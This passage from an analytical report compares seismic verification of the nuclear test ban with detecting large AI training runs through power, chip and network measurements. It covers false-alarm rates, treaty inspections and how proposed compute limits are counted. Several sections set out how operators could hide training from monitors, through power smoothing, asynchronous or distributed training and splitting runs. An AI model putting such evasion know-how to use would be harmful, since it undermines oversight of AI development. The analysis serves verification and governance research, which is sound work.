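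The final two rows depend on assumptions about the operator, so the 5.9 percent figure does not come from better measurement alone. Even that share could matter at a large site, because if it held across 100,000 chips, the hidden work would equal the full output of 5,900. But nobody has yet derived the limit for many chips together. The measurements came from the A100's own energy counter, and a meter outside the chip would also pick up cooling and power-conversion losses, which would add uncertainty.

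### Power smoothing

A data centre may remove the rhythm of training from its power draw for reasons other than concealment. Nvidia says that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and that repeated swings can stress equipment and cause resonance. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw can fall by 80 percent almost instantly when the chips pause to communicate, and that some new data centre projects have failed to get approval because of the risk to the grid.

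Choukse and colleagues examined remedies in software, in the chips and in the building's power equipment. Some are now in commercial products such as Nvidia's GB200, which lets operators limit how fast power rises, set a minimum level and delay the drop after work stops. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) also describes a "power burner" mode, which keeps power from falling too quickly when a job ends.

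Software can do much the same. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that keeps the chips busy with throwaway calculations during pauses. The program can use nearly 800 watts per chip, and it slowed the main work by less than 3 percent. The paper reports that it completely removed the training pulses from the cluster's power. The program was meant to protect the grid, and the paper doesn't test whether a sensitive detector could still find a trace of the rhythm. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker detected every run even when the operator partly filled the dips in power.

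Energy storage doesn't change how much power the chips use. A battery or capacitor supplies extra power during the busy part of each iteration and recharges during the pause. If power swings by 3 MW once a second and stays high for half of each second, the storage has to absorb and release only about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per cycle, but it has to do so 86,400 times a day. Supercapacitors tolerate frequent charging much better than batteries, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, but they can't supply power for minutes at a time. As of September 2026, *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) described the control needed for high-performance smoothing with large batteries as an open challenge.

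*EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads millisecond changes over 30 seconds or more. If it worked like a simple 30-second average, it would reduce a one-second cycle to at most about 1 percent of its original size, shrinking the 3 MW swing of 10,000 chips to about 30 kW. Smoothing would also shrink other fluctuations at similar frequencies, so the cycle might still stand out from them if it were stronger than the meter's own noise.

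Kimpson and colleagues simulated power equipment that suppresses a band of frequencies. When it removed 90 to 100 percent of the signal at the centre of a band around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the tracker still detected 45 to 63 percent of runs.

If an operator smooths its power draw with energy storage, a verifier can put the meter between the storage and the chips, where the power still rises and falls with each iteration. A meter on the storage would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge with each iteration. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier needs many more meters, much closer to the chips.

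That answer doesn't work when the chips do the smoothing. A chip that fills its pauses with throwaway work actually draws steadier power, so measuring at a different point outside the chip won't recover the missing dips. A fast probe on the chip's power cable might still distinguish the extra work from an optimizer update, but Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test this kind of smoothing. Network records might also help, because the chips still exchange gradients.

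Smoothing is likely to become more common. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes grid-connection requirements that would limit how strongly demand can oscillate at different frequencies. Under such rules, an honest operator might have to remove the signal that a verifier wants to measure.

### Whether disguise always costs something

Rahman and Tajdari think the defender has a structural advantage. If an operator can't fake the telemetry, it has to change the work to hide training, and they believe this would be uneconomic at frontier scale. The available measurements give this some support. Disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent on a single chip, and the most effective disguise against the facility meter needed 81 to 93 percent more compute.

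These costs are relative to today's usual methods, which engineers chose because they are efficient. An equally efficient new method with no regular cadence would remove the signature at no extra cost. Grid smoothing already comes close to this, slowing training by less than 3 percent and adding the cost of extra electricity. Storage costs money but needn't slow training. Nobody has measured the cost of disguise at frontier scale, so the claim that it would be uneconomic there is still a prediction.

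Some signatures of training are much more durable than others. The claim that none is permanent is right about the iteration cadence but too strong as a general rule.

| Feature | Why it exists | How it could weaken or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Outward push of an explosion | Gas pressure | It can't disappear, but a cavity can make the signal too weak to identify |
| Energy used in training | Every operation needs energy | More efficient chips use less, and other work uses energy too |
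| Weight updates | Training has to change the model | They can be brief, and other work can obscure them |
| Gradient exchange | Engineers split a run across chips | Different training methods may need smaller or less frequent exchanges |
| Iteration cadence | Chips work in step | Asynchronous training or power smoothing could remove it |

The cadence is both the easiest feature to detect from outside the building and the easiest to change. An agreement could make some of these engineering habits compulsory. It might allow energy storage only where inspectors can put a meter behind it, or require operators to declare any smoothing done by the chips. *Identifying Seismic Events* suggested similar rules for mining, including inspections and advance notice of certain chemical explosions. Such rules would leave an operator with fewer innocent explanations for a signal that the verifier can't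 interpret.

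## Labelled examples and false alarms

To set a threshold, a verifier needs recordings whose source it already knows from other evidence. Seismologists call this ground truth, and computer scientists call it labelled data. Seismologists have recordings of many earthquakes but only a limited and uneven set from nuclear explosions. Computer scientists can produce labelled runs at will, but so far only at a tiny fraction of the scale that an agreement would limit.

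### Known nuclear explosions

Between 1945 and 1996, countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests at over 60 locations. Many are little help in calibrating a discriminant because they took place above ground or left no good recordings. When Selby, Marshall and Bowers revised the mb:Ms screening line, they collected magnitudes for 409 underground explosions, about a fifth of the total. Most underground tests also took place at a few sites.

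A single station may have recorded only a few explosions. Kim, Fisk and Bottone, in *Analysis of Regional Seismic Data for Underground Explosions*, collected digital recordings of 13 Chinese tests from a station in northern Kazakhstan. One showed only P waves and three had poor resolution, which left nine. For Makanchi, the nearest suitable station outside China, they had recordings of four tests, the smallest of which was mb 4.9. The United States says a station at Makanchi recorded the disputed event of June 2020, at magnitude 2.75. An analyst comparing that event with the four tests has to extrapolate across more than two magnitude units.

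If the P/S ratio rises with the size of the explosion, a threshold based on large tests might miss small ones. Ringdal and colleagues reported in 1999 that larger tests at Novaya Zemlya had higher ratios. Kim and colleagues found the same trend at 2 Hz, where the logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.37 per magnitude unit, but it rose by only 0.04 at 4 Hz. The Chinese tests showed little or no trend.

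The Novaya Zemlya trend depended heavily on the two smallest tests, which were the only single explosions. Each of the others consisted of several explosions in separate tunnels. The label "nuclear test" was correct for all of them, but it covered different kinds of source.

The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for civil engineering and for surveys of the Earth's crust, often far from its test sites. Recordings of these explosions are valuable because they show what a nuclear explosion looks like away from the test sites, and Kim and colleagues collected them for later work.

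### Chemical explosions for calibration

Researchers can still set off chemical explosions and choose their size, depth and surrounding rock. The main American programme is the Source Physics Experiment in Nevada. The programme began with six explosions in granite between 2010 and 2016, followed by four in dry, loose sediment in 2018 and 2019, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Earthquake or underground explosion?* Researchers can compare the recordings with those of old nuclear tests at the same site.

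The third phase deals with the harder problem of telling explosions from shallow earthquakes. In 1993, Rock Valley in southern Nevada had a series of unusually shallow earthquakes. The largest was about magnitude 3.7, and eleven more above magnitude 2 followed, at depths of 1 to 3 km. Abbott and Zeiler (2023) report that comparing these earthquakes with nearby nuclear tests revealed gaps in seismologists' ability to tell the two apart.

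Researchers plan to set off a chemical explosion where one of the Rock Valley earthquakes happened and record it at the same stations. An earthquake and an explosion usually differ in depth, rock and the path their seismic waves take, as well as in type, so it's hard to know which difference affected the recordings. This experiment should remove most of the differences other than type. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Desert shake up* says researchers expect the explosion to have effects similar to those of a low-yield nuclear weapon.

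Preparing for a single comparison takes years. *The Rock Valley Direct Comparison* (Dietel, Bonner and colleagues, 2025) reports that drillers finished a 2 km borehole through the fault zone in spring 2025. The explosion had still not taken place when Smith, Gochenour and colleagues (2026) submitted *Observations of Seismicity in the Rock Valley Fault Zone* at the end of August 2026.

A separate programme has already set off a large chemical explosion elsewhere in Nevada. *Seismic Observations and Aftershock Analysis from a Fully Coupled Chemical Explosion* describes the explosion, which took place in Aqueduct Mesa on 18 October 2023, in layers of tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash. "Fully coupled" means that there was no large cavity to weaken the waves. Instruments recorded signals at distances from tens of metres to at least 250 km.

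### Regions with no known explosions

Most countries have never had a nuclear test, so analysts often have to use a discriminant without local examples. They can calibrate it on local earthquakes, using the P/S corrections for path and size described earlier.

This relies on explosions having higher P/S ratios than earthquakes everywhere. Walter, Matzel and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Observations of Earthquake-Explosion Discrimination Using P/S Ratios*, compared nearby earthquakes and explosions at test sites in Nevada, Kazakhstan, China, the Russian Arctic, India, Pakistan and North Korea. At 6–8 Hz the explosions had clearly higher ratios at every site. They planned to test their corrections on well-documented American events before using them at stations in Eurasia and Africa.

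Analysts have to work out the corrections for each station. For North Korea's 2006 test, one station's data separated the explosion from earthquakes about equally well at all frequencies above 2 Hz, while at another the separation kept improving up to 8 Hz. At the end of 2025, the treaty's monitoring network had 155 certified seismic stations, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Regions with few earthquakes also provide few examples for calibration. The nearest suitable earthquakes to the 2006 test were about 100 km away.

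Analysts can also use a model to predict an explosion's mb and Ms, without needing data from a local explosion. The source model that Anderson and colleagues use for mb:Ms needs four quantities: the explosion's yield, its depth, a measure of how the rock deforms, and how strongly the explosion breaks the rock. Analysts can estimate a plausible range for each from local geology, past tests and the seismic signal itself. If the model's assumptions about the rock are wrong, the threshold will be wrong too.

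Industrial blasts can provide a partial check. Walter and colleagues were using chemical explosions in Arizona to study whether such blasts could help calibrate regions that lack nuclear data. Researchers would have to choose examples carefully, because a blast of many small charges can look quite different from a single bomb, as at the Kiruna mine.

### Labelled recordings of AI workloads

Workload researchers can get ground truth much more easily, by starting a program and recording it. The table compares the main labelled datasets that include training.

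| Dataset | Recordings | Chips | Size of AI models | Disguised training | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud challenge | 3,430 jobs, over 17,000 recordings | One supercomputer | 26 neural networks of various kinds | None | Recordings |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs, 117 chip-hours | Nine models, up to eight chips together | Up to 70 billion weights in training | 421 runs | Workload code |
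| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 recordings of five seconds | One H200 | 4 to 21 billion weights | 680 recordings | Recordings |
| Kimpson | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | One H200 | 168 million weights | Five kinds | Recordings |

Unusually, the 2026 datasets include disguised workloads, for which seismology has no good equivalent. But the last three datasets together contain only about 143 chip-hours, less than a training run on 10,000 chips uses in one minute. None of the three includes training across several servers, which a facility meter would have to detect.

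The 2026 datasets also cover only Nvidia chips. Rahman and Tajdari note that they did not test chips designed by AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon. Their workloads did not include inference for many users at once, which large AI services run all day. A classifier might therefore raise more false alarms at a real data centre than in their tests.

### The missing frontier run

The most important missing example is the measured power of a data centre during a frontier training run, together with a reliable record of what the chips were doing. Without one, Kimpson and colleagues had to test the cadence tracker on simulated power. They used a model of training from Ko and Zhu, who had checked it only loosely, against public power recordings and the experience of data centre engineers. Ko and Zhu could not test the model quantitatively because facility-scale measurements are proprietary.

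The published measurements from Microsoft and OpenAI show that such recordings exist, but a few graphs aren't enough to set a threshold. Dominion Energy's recordings from Virginia lack a record of what the computers were running, which the data centre's operator or customers presumably have. If the load was training, combining that record with Dominion's recordings would produce a much better example than any researchers now have.

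Recordings of inference are just as important, because they are needed to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. The tracker's 1 percent false-alarm rate depends on an untested model of inference, so the rate at a real facility could be much higher. Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to record training on many chips, but they do not yet have the hardware.

### How long labels stay useful

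A good recording of a nuclear test from 1976 is still useful because explosions and the rock between the site and the station have changed little. Analysts can also apply new methods to it. They need to know how the old instrument responded to ground motion, and they need to recheck a station when its equipment changes. In 2025, the CTBTO revalidated four seismic stations, in Oman, Finland, Jordan and Venezuela, after equipment changes.

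Labels for computing can go out of date much faster. The classifiers for the Summit supercomputer lost accuracy within three months as people began running different jobs on the same hardware. New chips can also make labels outdated. Nvidia's GB200 can smooth its own power draw, so recordings from older chips may show a rhythm that newer chips no longer produce.

Old labels may still be useful when a new chip appears, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked well on chip models it had not seen. A new training method is probably a bigger problem. If chips no longer worked in step, recordings of the old rhythm would not help in recognising the new method, even if they had worked across different chips.

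Computer scientists can replace their labelled examples cheaply, while seismologists can't repeat a nuclear test. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, repeating all of Rahman and Tajdari's experiments would cost about $350 in chip time. This advantage disappears at frontier scale, where a run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months and nobody would repeat one just to collect labels.

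### Who could supply frontier labels

The practical way to get labelled examples is to record runs that developers are carrying out anyway. Developers have the best records of these runs but may worry about what they disclose. Even a simple power meter can show when a run started, how often it stopped and how long each iteration took. From this, a competitor might work out something about the size of the model or the efficiency of the cluster.

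Some of this information isn't necessary for calibration. The cadence tracker compares each frequency with others in the same recording, so multiplying every reading by the same number doesn't change its score. A developer could therefore rescale its data to hide the total power. It could also share the data only after releasing the model, or let an outside laboratory test detectors on the data without giving the laboratory a copy. These arrangements would work for most research on detection, but testing whether power is consistent with declared work would require the original scale.

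A cloud company could record its customers' runs if their contracts allowed it. A utility could supply the power data, while its customer supplied only a log of when it ran training and inference. Governments could also pay for large runs on public supercomputers and publish everything. These runs would probably be smaller than the largest commercial ones, but even 1,000 chips training together would be a big improvement on eight.

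A treaty verifier also needs to be able to trust the labels. An operator that expects to be monitored might supply a run with an unusually obvious rhythm, or label some training as inference. The verifier would want to use its own meter, choose the recording times and check the operator's claims against the code or logs. Research data collected before any agreement might be easier to trust, because operators would have less reason to distort it.

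### How examples set a threshold

The examples a verifier needs depend on which error it wants to control. Test-ban screening uses data from explosions to set its threshold, because it limits how often a real explosion is set aside. The cadence tracker limits false alarms, so its threshold is set with harmless recordings.

This choice makes calibration harder in seismology, where examples of explosions are rare, and easier in computing, where examples of permitted work are plentiful. In computing, however, it leaves the detection rate uncertain until someone tests the detector on real AI training.

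A simple calculation shows how many examples are enough. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent examples is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If a classifier has a small error rate r, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent examples is about e^(-rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So a verifier needs about 3/r examples with no errors to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below r.

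| Claim to support | Examples needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 false alarm in 1,000 five-minute windows | 3,000 harmless windows, or about 10 days at one facility |
| Fewer than 1 missed explosion in 100 | 300 explosions |
| Fewer than 1 missed training run in 100 | 300 training runs |

The verifier can easily collect ten days of harmless recordings, but would want more because windows from one facility aren't fully independent. The 409 explosions used for the mb:Ms line are enough for a claim about the whole world, but almost no single region has 300. Nobody is likely to have labelled recordings of 300 frontier runs either. One three-month run contains about 26,000 five-minute windows, but they share the same chips, software and usual cadence, so they count as little more than one example for estimating how many runs a detector would miss.

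A verifier could collect harmless recordings at the monitored facility, but it would have to be sure that no prohibited training was taking place, since that could corrupt the reference. As an alternative, Kimpson and colleagues suggest generating artificial harmless recordings from each real one. If a facility is allowed to run small training jobs, the harmless examples must include them.

Anderson and colleagues point out another problem that can arise when there are few explosions. The explosions used for calibration sometimes vary much more than the earthquakes do. Suppose that on some scale earthquakes average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and explosions average −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. An event at +1.0 should be easy to tell from an explosion, because it is on the far side of the earthquakes from the explosions. But it is five standard deviations from the earthquake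 average and only 3.7 from the explosion average, so a method that simply picks the likelier group would label it an explosion, by a factor of about 100. Anderson and colleagues avoid this by using the same spread for both groups.

The right threshold depends on the user. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to miss less, while a cloud company might accept more misses to avoid falsely accusing its customers. The choice mattered little in Kimpson's signature check, where the monitor caught every episode of hidden training whether the threshold was set so that 1 percent or 10 percent of calibration windows exceeded it.

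### How many alarms would be real

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate means about 2.9 false alarms a day at each harmless facility, or roughly 1,050 a year.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how many facilities are cheating. Suppose a verifier monitors many similar facilities, and any facility hiding a training run trains all day. The first two columns of results below treat each five-minute alarm separately. The last column uses the day-long test described earlier, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and a detection rate of 87 percent. "Best disguise" means the disguise that hides 73 percent of five-minute windows.

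| Facilities with a hidden run | Five-minute alarm, no disguise | Five-minute alarm, best disguise | Day-long alarm, best disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 21% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 3% | 47% |

For example, among 100 facilities with one cheater, the 99 honest ones produce about 285 false alarms a day. The cheater produces 288 real alarms if it doesn't disguise its training, and about 78 if it does.

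Combining the evidence over a day helps so much because a training run keeps producing alarms at the same facility. A facility with 78 alarms in a day stands out from others with about three. But a verifier would probably have to restart the day-long test regularly, because its running product tends to shrink towards zero during harmless periods, and evidence from a training run that began months later would first have to offset that shrinkage. If the verifier restarted the test every day, each honest facility would have a false alarm about once every three years, or about 36 a year across 100 facilities.

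The share of alarms that are real in a published experiment can be misleading for the same reason. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 percent of the windows their classifier labelled as training did come from training. That figure and the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates imply that about 54 percent of the windows in the experiment came from training. If only 1 percent of windows came from training, about 25 percent of the same classifier's alarms would be real. At 0.1 percent, about 3 percent would be real.

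*25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, reports that the treaty's data centre recorded 760,000 reviewed events between June 1999 and May 2023, or about 31,700 a year. Most were seismic, but the total includes some events detected through sound in the ocean or atmosphere. The current annual figure may be higher, since Qorbani and colleagues say that better station coverage and analysis tools have greatly increased the number of events recorded. Anderson and Selby's count of 12,120 events for 2008 is far below the average, possibly because they excluded some kinds of event.

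A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, applied to 31,700 seismic events a year worldwide, would produce about 317 false alarms a year. If a nuclear explosion happens every three years and the test always detects it, only about 1 in 950 alarms would be real. A test with the same false-alarm rate, run on one data centre every five minutes, would produce more than three times as many false alarms a year as the seismic test.

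The data centre's actual screening leaves many more events than this. A conference poster by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham gives the share of events expected in each category. The last column shows those shares of the average 31,700 events a year.

| Result of screening | Share | Events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 32% | 10,100 |
| Not considered, because mb is below 3.5 | 35% | 11,100 |
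| Not enough data | 19% | 6,000 |
| Not screened out | 14% | 4,400 |

The centre screened out all but about 30 percent of the events it could test. Treating each remaining event as an alarm would be a mistake, since only about 1 in 13,000 of them would be a nuclear test.

A second discriminant would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Two independent tests, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, would both flag only about three harmless events a year, and nearly 1 in 10 of the events flagged by both would be real. In practice, the errors are often related. For example, the Utah mine collapse of 1981 looked like an explosion on both its P/S ratio and its mb:Ms.

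Location can make a much bigger difference. Suppose the area around Novaya Zemlya has one harmless event a year above mb 3.5, slightly more than Ringdal and colleagues counted. A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm there once a century. If an analyst expected a nuclear test in the area once every 20 years, an alarm would have about an 83 percent chance of being real. If the analyst expected one every 1,000 years, the chance would be about 9 percent. Two governments with different views of Russia could therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same seismic evidence.

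## What a correct identification proves

Even a perfectly accurate sensor could not show that someone had broken an agreement, because in both fields sensors detect a wider class of activity than the rules prohibit. Mining companies set off explosions legally, and most AI training runs are far too small for any proposed agreement to forbid.

### Chemical explosions and mine blasts

Size helps somewhat in telling a chemical explosion from a nuclear one. According to *Identifying Seismic Events*, most chemical explosions are below mb 4.0, though a few reach about 4.5. An explosion of mb 5.5 is therefore almost certainly nuclear. A few tons of explosive can produce an mb of 2.0, and at that level a monitoring programme for the Soviet Union would have faced perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 chemical explosions a year.

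Most large mine blasts consist of many charges fired in sequence, which changes the record. If N equal charges go off τ seconds apart and each produces the same wave, the blast's amplitude at frequency f, compared with that of a single charge, is

|sin(πNfτ) / sin(πfτ)|

A blast of 100 charges fired 25 milliseconds apart lasts about 2.5 seconds. At 1 Hz, where analysts measure mb, the waves from different charges mostly cancel, and the amplitude is only 13 percent of what it would be if all the charges fired at once. That lowers mb by about 0.9. At 0.05 Hz, where analysts measure Ms, the amplitude falls by only 3 percent, because 2.5 seconds is short compared with a 20-second wave. Lowering mb while leaving Ms almost unchanged makes the blast look more like an earthquake.

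Waves from charges fired 25 milliseconds apart are in step at 40 Hz, because one cycle lasts exactly 25 milliseconds. Real delays vary a little, which blurs this pattern, but *Identifying Seismic Events* cites recordings at 30 to 50 Hz that suggest a distinctive signature for delayed firing. Analysts would need stations close to the mine, since such high frequencies fade quickly. The signature shows only that miners fired charges in sequence. It doesn't rule out a nuclear explosion of less than a kiloton, which large enough charges might mask.

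Chemical explosions above about 500 tons that go off all at once are rare, and they are usually shallow enough to leave a crater or other visible damage. Such damage without radioactive traces points to a chemical explosion.

Under the treaty, states should also report large blasts. According to *Confidence-Building Measures*, an analysis of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States wanted reporting to be compulsory, but other states thought that would be a burden and doubted its value, so it is voluntary. States should report any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more, in advance if possible. For other large blasts, they should report where the sites are and roughly how often they blast. The United States interprets "single" as simultaneous, which puts a blast with delays in the second group. Canada has drafted a legal duty to report single explosions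 of this size, but the Department of Justice Canada lists it as not in force.

In hard rock, a 300-tonne explosion corresponds to about mb 4.1 on the usual formula. The blasts of around 200 tons that American mines set off in the 1980s would have been below the reporting level, as would any chemical explosion as small as the disputed event of June 2020.

### Who judges, and what an inspection can settle

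The treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023) says that states make the final judgement about what an event was, and that the data centre's products don't prejudge it. A state can also ask the centre to apply the state's own screening criteria to the data, free of charge, so two governments could receive different lists of suspicious events from the same recordings.

A strong case needs radioactive traces to show that an explosion was nuclear, and seismic waves to show where it happened, since the wind may have carried the traces a long way. Radioactive traces were found in the 2010 case in North Korea, but there is no agreement that an explosion took place. The 2020 case at Lop Nor has a seismic signal, but no one has published evidence of radioactive traces.

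Once the treaty is in force, an inspection could supply the missing evidence. A state can request one based on data from the monitoring network, its own lawfully obtained technical information, or both.

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accused state explains the event | Within 72 hours of being asked |
| Executive Council decides | Within 96 hours of the request, with at least 30 of 51 members in favour |
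| Inspectors arrive in the country | Within 6 days of the request |
| Inspectors start work | Within 72 hours of arriving |
| Inspectors send a progress report | Within 25 days of approval; work continues unless a majority of the Council objects |
| Inspectors drill for samples | Only if a majority of the Council agrees |
| Inspection ends | After 60 days, or up to 130 if a majority agrees |

The inspection area can't exceed 1,000 square kilometres or stretch more than 50 km in any direction. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 km, so the seismic location has to be fairly accurate. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events of June 2020 are about 59 km apart, too far for one inspection to cover both.

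Inspectors begin by taking photographs, measuring radiation, sampling soil, water and gas, and using seismometers to detect aftershocks. If the inspection continues, they can use radar and seismic surveys to look for cavities and broken rock. The inspected state can declare up to 50 square kilometres of restricted sites, each no larger than 4 square kilometres. It can also limit radiation instruments to showing only whether the relevant kinds of radiation are present.

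A radioactive sample from a recent underground explosion would be nearly conclusive. Finding nothing would be less conclusive, because the inspectors might have looked in the wrong place. The Council then considers whether anyone has broken the treaty. It can also penalise a state for a frivolous inspection request by making it pay for the preparations or suspending its right to request more.

### From a periodic load to a violation

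Proving that an explosion was nuclear proves a violation of the test ban, because the treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. Proving a violation of an agreement that limits AI training takes more steps.

| Finding | Permitted explanation | What the verifier needs next |
|---|---|---|
| The site's power has a regular rhythm | Batch inference, a simulation or power equipment | Measurements from the chips or the network |
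| A chip's work doesn't match its declaration | Permitted work that the operator forgot to declare | Information about what is running |
| The chips are training a model | A small research run or fine-tuning | The total number of operations |
| Training jobs together exceed the limit | Several unrelated models | Evidence that the jobs produced one model |

Recognising that a job is training doesn't show how large it is. Fine-tuning, for example, uses the same forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates as training from scratch, but usually far fewer of them. At six operations per weight and token, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 15,000 times as many. On 1,000 A100 chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the first job would take just under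 an hour and the second about 19 months. A five-minute recording might be enough to correctly identify both as training, but not to tell them apart.

### What current proposals would limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four set numerical limits on training. The lead authors on those four are Aaron Scher, Ananthi Al Ramiah, Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre. Scher's is a 2025 draft agreement, separate from his work with Thiergart. The last column assumes 10,000 A100 chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

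| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above | Prohibited above | Time to reach the prohibited level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 9 days |
| Al Ramiah | None given | 10²⁵ operations | 3 months |
| Miotti | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 25 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 25 years |

A six-month run on those chips would therefore violate two of the proposals and be allowed, with a licence, under the other two.

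Scher's proposal sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, the further training of an existing model. A verifier would therefore have to distinguish training from inference, and also post-training from training a new model. Miotti's proposal requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however little computing they use. No measurement of power or traffic could show whether such a change had taken place.

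Miotti and Aguirre each also propose limits on processing speed. They would require licences above 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second respectively, and ban speeds above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. The 10,000 chips in the example could do up to about 3 × 10¹⁸, so they would need a licence under both proposals. If such a limit applies to the equipment an operator has, a verifier can check it by counting chips, without recognising training.

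The number of operations is only a rough measure of danger. A run above the limit would violate the agreement even if the model were harmless, and a much smaller run might produce a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart say the size of the main training run is sometimes a proxy for risk, and they expect that agreements may eventually have to cover post-training or inference.

### Adding up split runs

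A limit on total operations has little effect if an operator can divide a run into smaller jobs that are each judged separately. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank transfer to avoid a reporting rule. The jobs might run one after another, each continuing from the previous job's weights, or at the same time with different cloud companies.

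Their method first checks whether each job exceeds thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds all three, or that the customer declares as training, is labelled "training". A job that exceeds only one or two is "potentially training", and the rest are "non-training". For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ for a single job, to avoid missing pieces of a larger run.

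The method then adds up the operations in a customer's jobs if they run in sequence, or if they run in parallel and exchange more than a set amount of data. Twenty such jobs of 6 × 10²⁴ operations are each well below the legal limit, but they total 1.2 × 10²⁶, so a regulator would inspect them.

Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't evade these thresholds by disguising their work, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the computing that training needs. This is a sensible reason to use broad categories, though they support the argument with analysis rather than an experiment. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, so the thresholds would have to keep falling to cover models of the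 same ability.

The method also relies on cloud companies knowing who their customers are and sharing records, across borders if necessary. A large total doesn't prove there was one large run, since a company that trained twenty unrelated models could have the same total. An inspector would need to show that each job started from weights an earlier job had produced. The saved copies of weights that Shavit proposed could help.

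An operator can also show that its chips had too little unexplained time for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks as much of it as possible, and both look at the chip-hours left unexplained. Suppose the operator of a site with 10,000 A100 chips can account for 95 percent of their time over 90 days. The remaining 1.08 million chip-hours are enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations at 40 percent of maximum speed. That is below Scher's limit of 10²⁴ for a new model but above his limit for post-training. Three such sites together would exceed both limits, so the verifier has to add up unexplained time across sites, as well as suspicious jobs.

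### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the chips may spend most of their time on inference, generating answers. A program or another model scores the answers, and the chips then adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

At two operations per weight to generate a token and six to train on it, generation accounts for 25 percent of the operations if the chips train on every token once. But decode is slow. Suppose the chips reach 5 percent of their maximum speed during generation and 40 percent during training. Generation then takes up

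(2 / 0.05) / (2 / 0.05 + 6 / 0.40) = 40 / 55

or 73 percent of the chip time. If the operator throws away half the answers and trains on the rest, the share rises to 84 percent. The speeds are invented, and the real share depends on the model, the length of the answers and how often the chips reuse them.

A classifier could be right about every recording in this last case and still label only 16 percent of the work as training. If some chips only generate answers, the classifier would correctly label all their work as inference, even though they are part of a training run. The verifier would have to link those chips to the ones that update the model's weights. One possible clue is that the generating chips need new copies of the weights after the updates, whereas an ordinary service changes its model much less often.

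The rules also need to specify which operations count. Counting generation as well as updates makes the total a third larger if the chips train on every token they generate, and two-thirds larger if they discard half the answers. A run could therefore be legal under one count and illegal under the other.

### Asynchronous and distributed training

In asynchronous training, groups of chips update the weights without waiting for each other. Each chip's work may look much the same, but the site's total power becomes steadier. If 10,000 chips working in step cause a 3 MW swing in power, dividing them into nine independent groups would reduce the swing to about 1 MW.

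Distributed training splits a run between sites that exchange updates less often than in standard training. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication by a factor of about 500 while matching the results of standard training. The experiments used four servers with eight H100 chips each and models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, so they don't show whether the method works at frontier scale.

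| Type of training | Chip measurements | Site power | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, one site | Regular optimizer updates | Strong rhythm | Gradient exchange in every iteration, inside the site |
| Asynchronous, one site | Updates at different times on different chips | Weaker, blurred rhythm | Exchanges spread out over time |
| Distributed, several sites | Regular updates at each site | A smaller rhythm at each site | Occasional large transfers between sites |
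| Reinforcement learning with separate generating chips | Updates on only some chips | Mostly like inference | New weights sent to the generating chips |

For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 140 GB. If the sites exchange updates every 500 iterations and an iteration takes one second, an exchange happens about every eight minutes. Seferis and Fist think a verifier could recognise such regular transfers, especially since ordinary training runs have little reason to send data outside. The one way they see their method failing is if separate parts of a model could be trained with almost no communication and combined at the end. Researchers have tried this only at small scale.

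The facility meter has a different problem with distributed training. Kimpson and colleagues tested it on runs that used 90 percent of a site's computing power, so their tests don't show how well it would detect a smaller share of a larger run. The meter might also detect training at each of four sites without showing that they were working on the same model. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

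### What should follow an alarm

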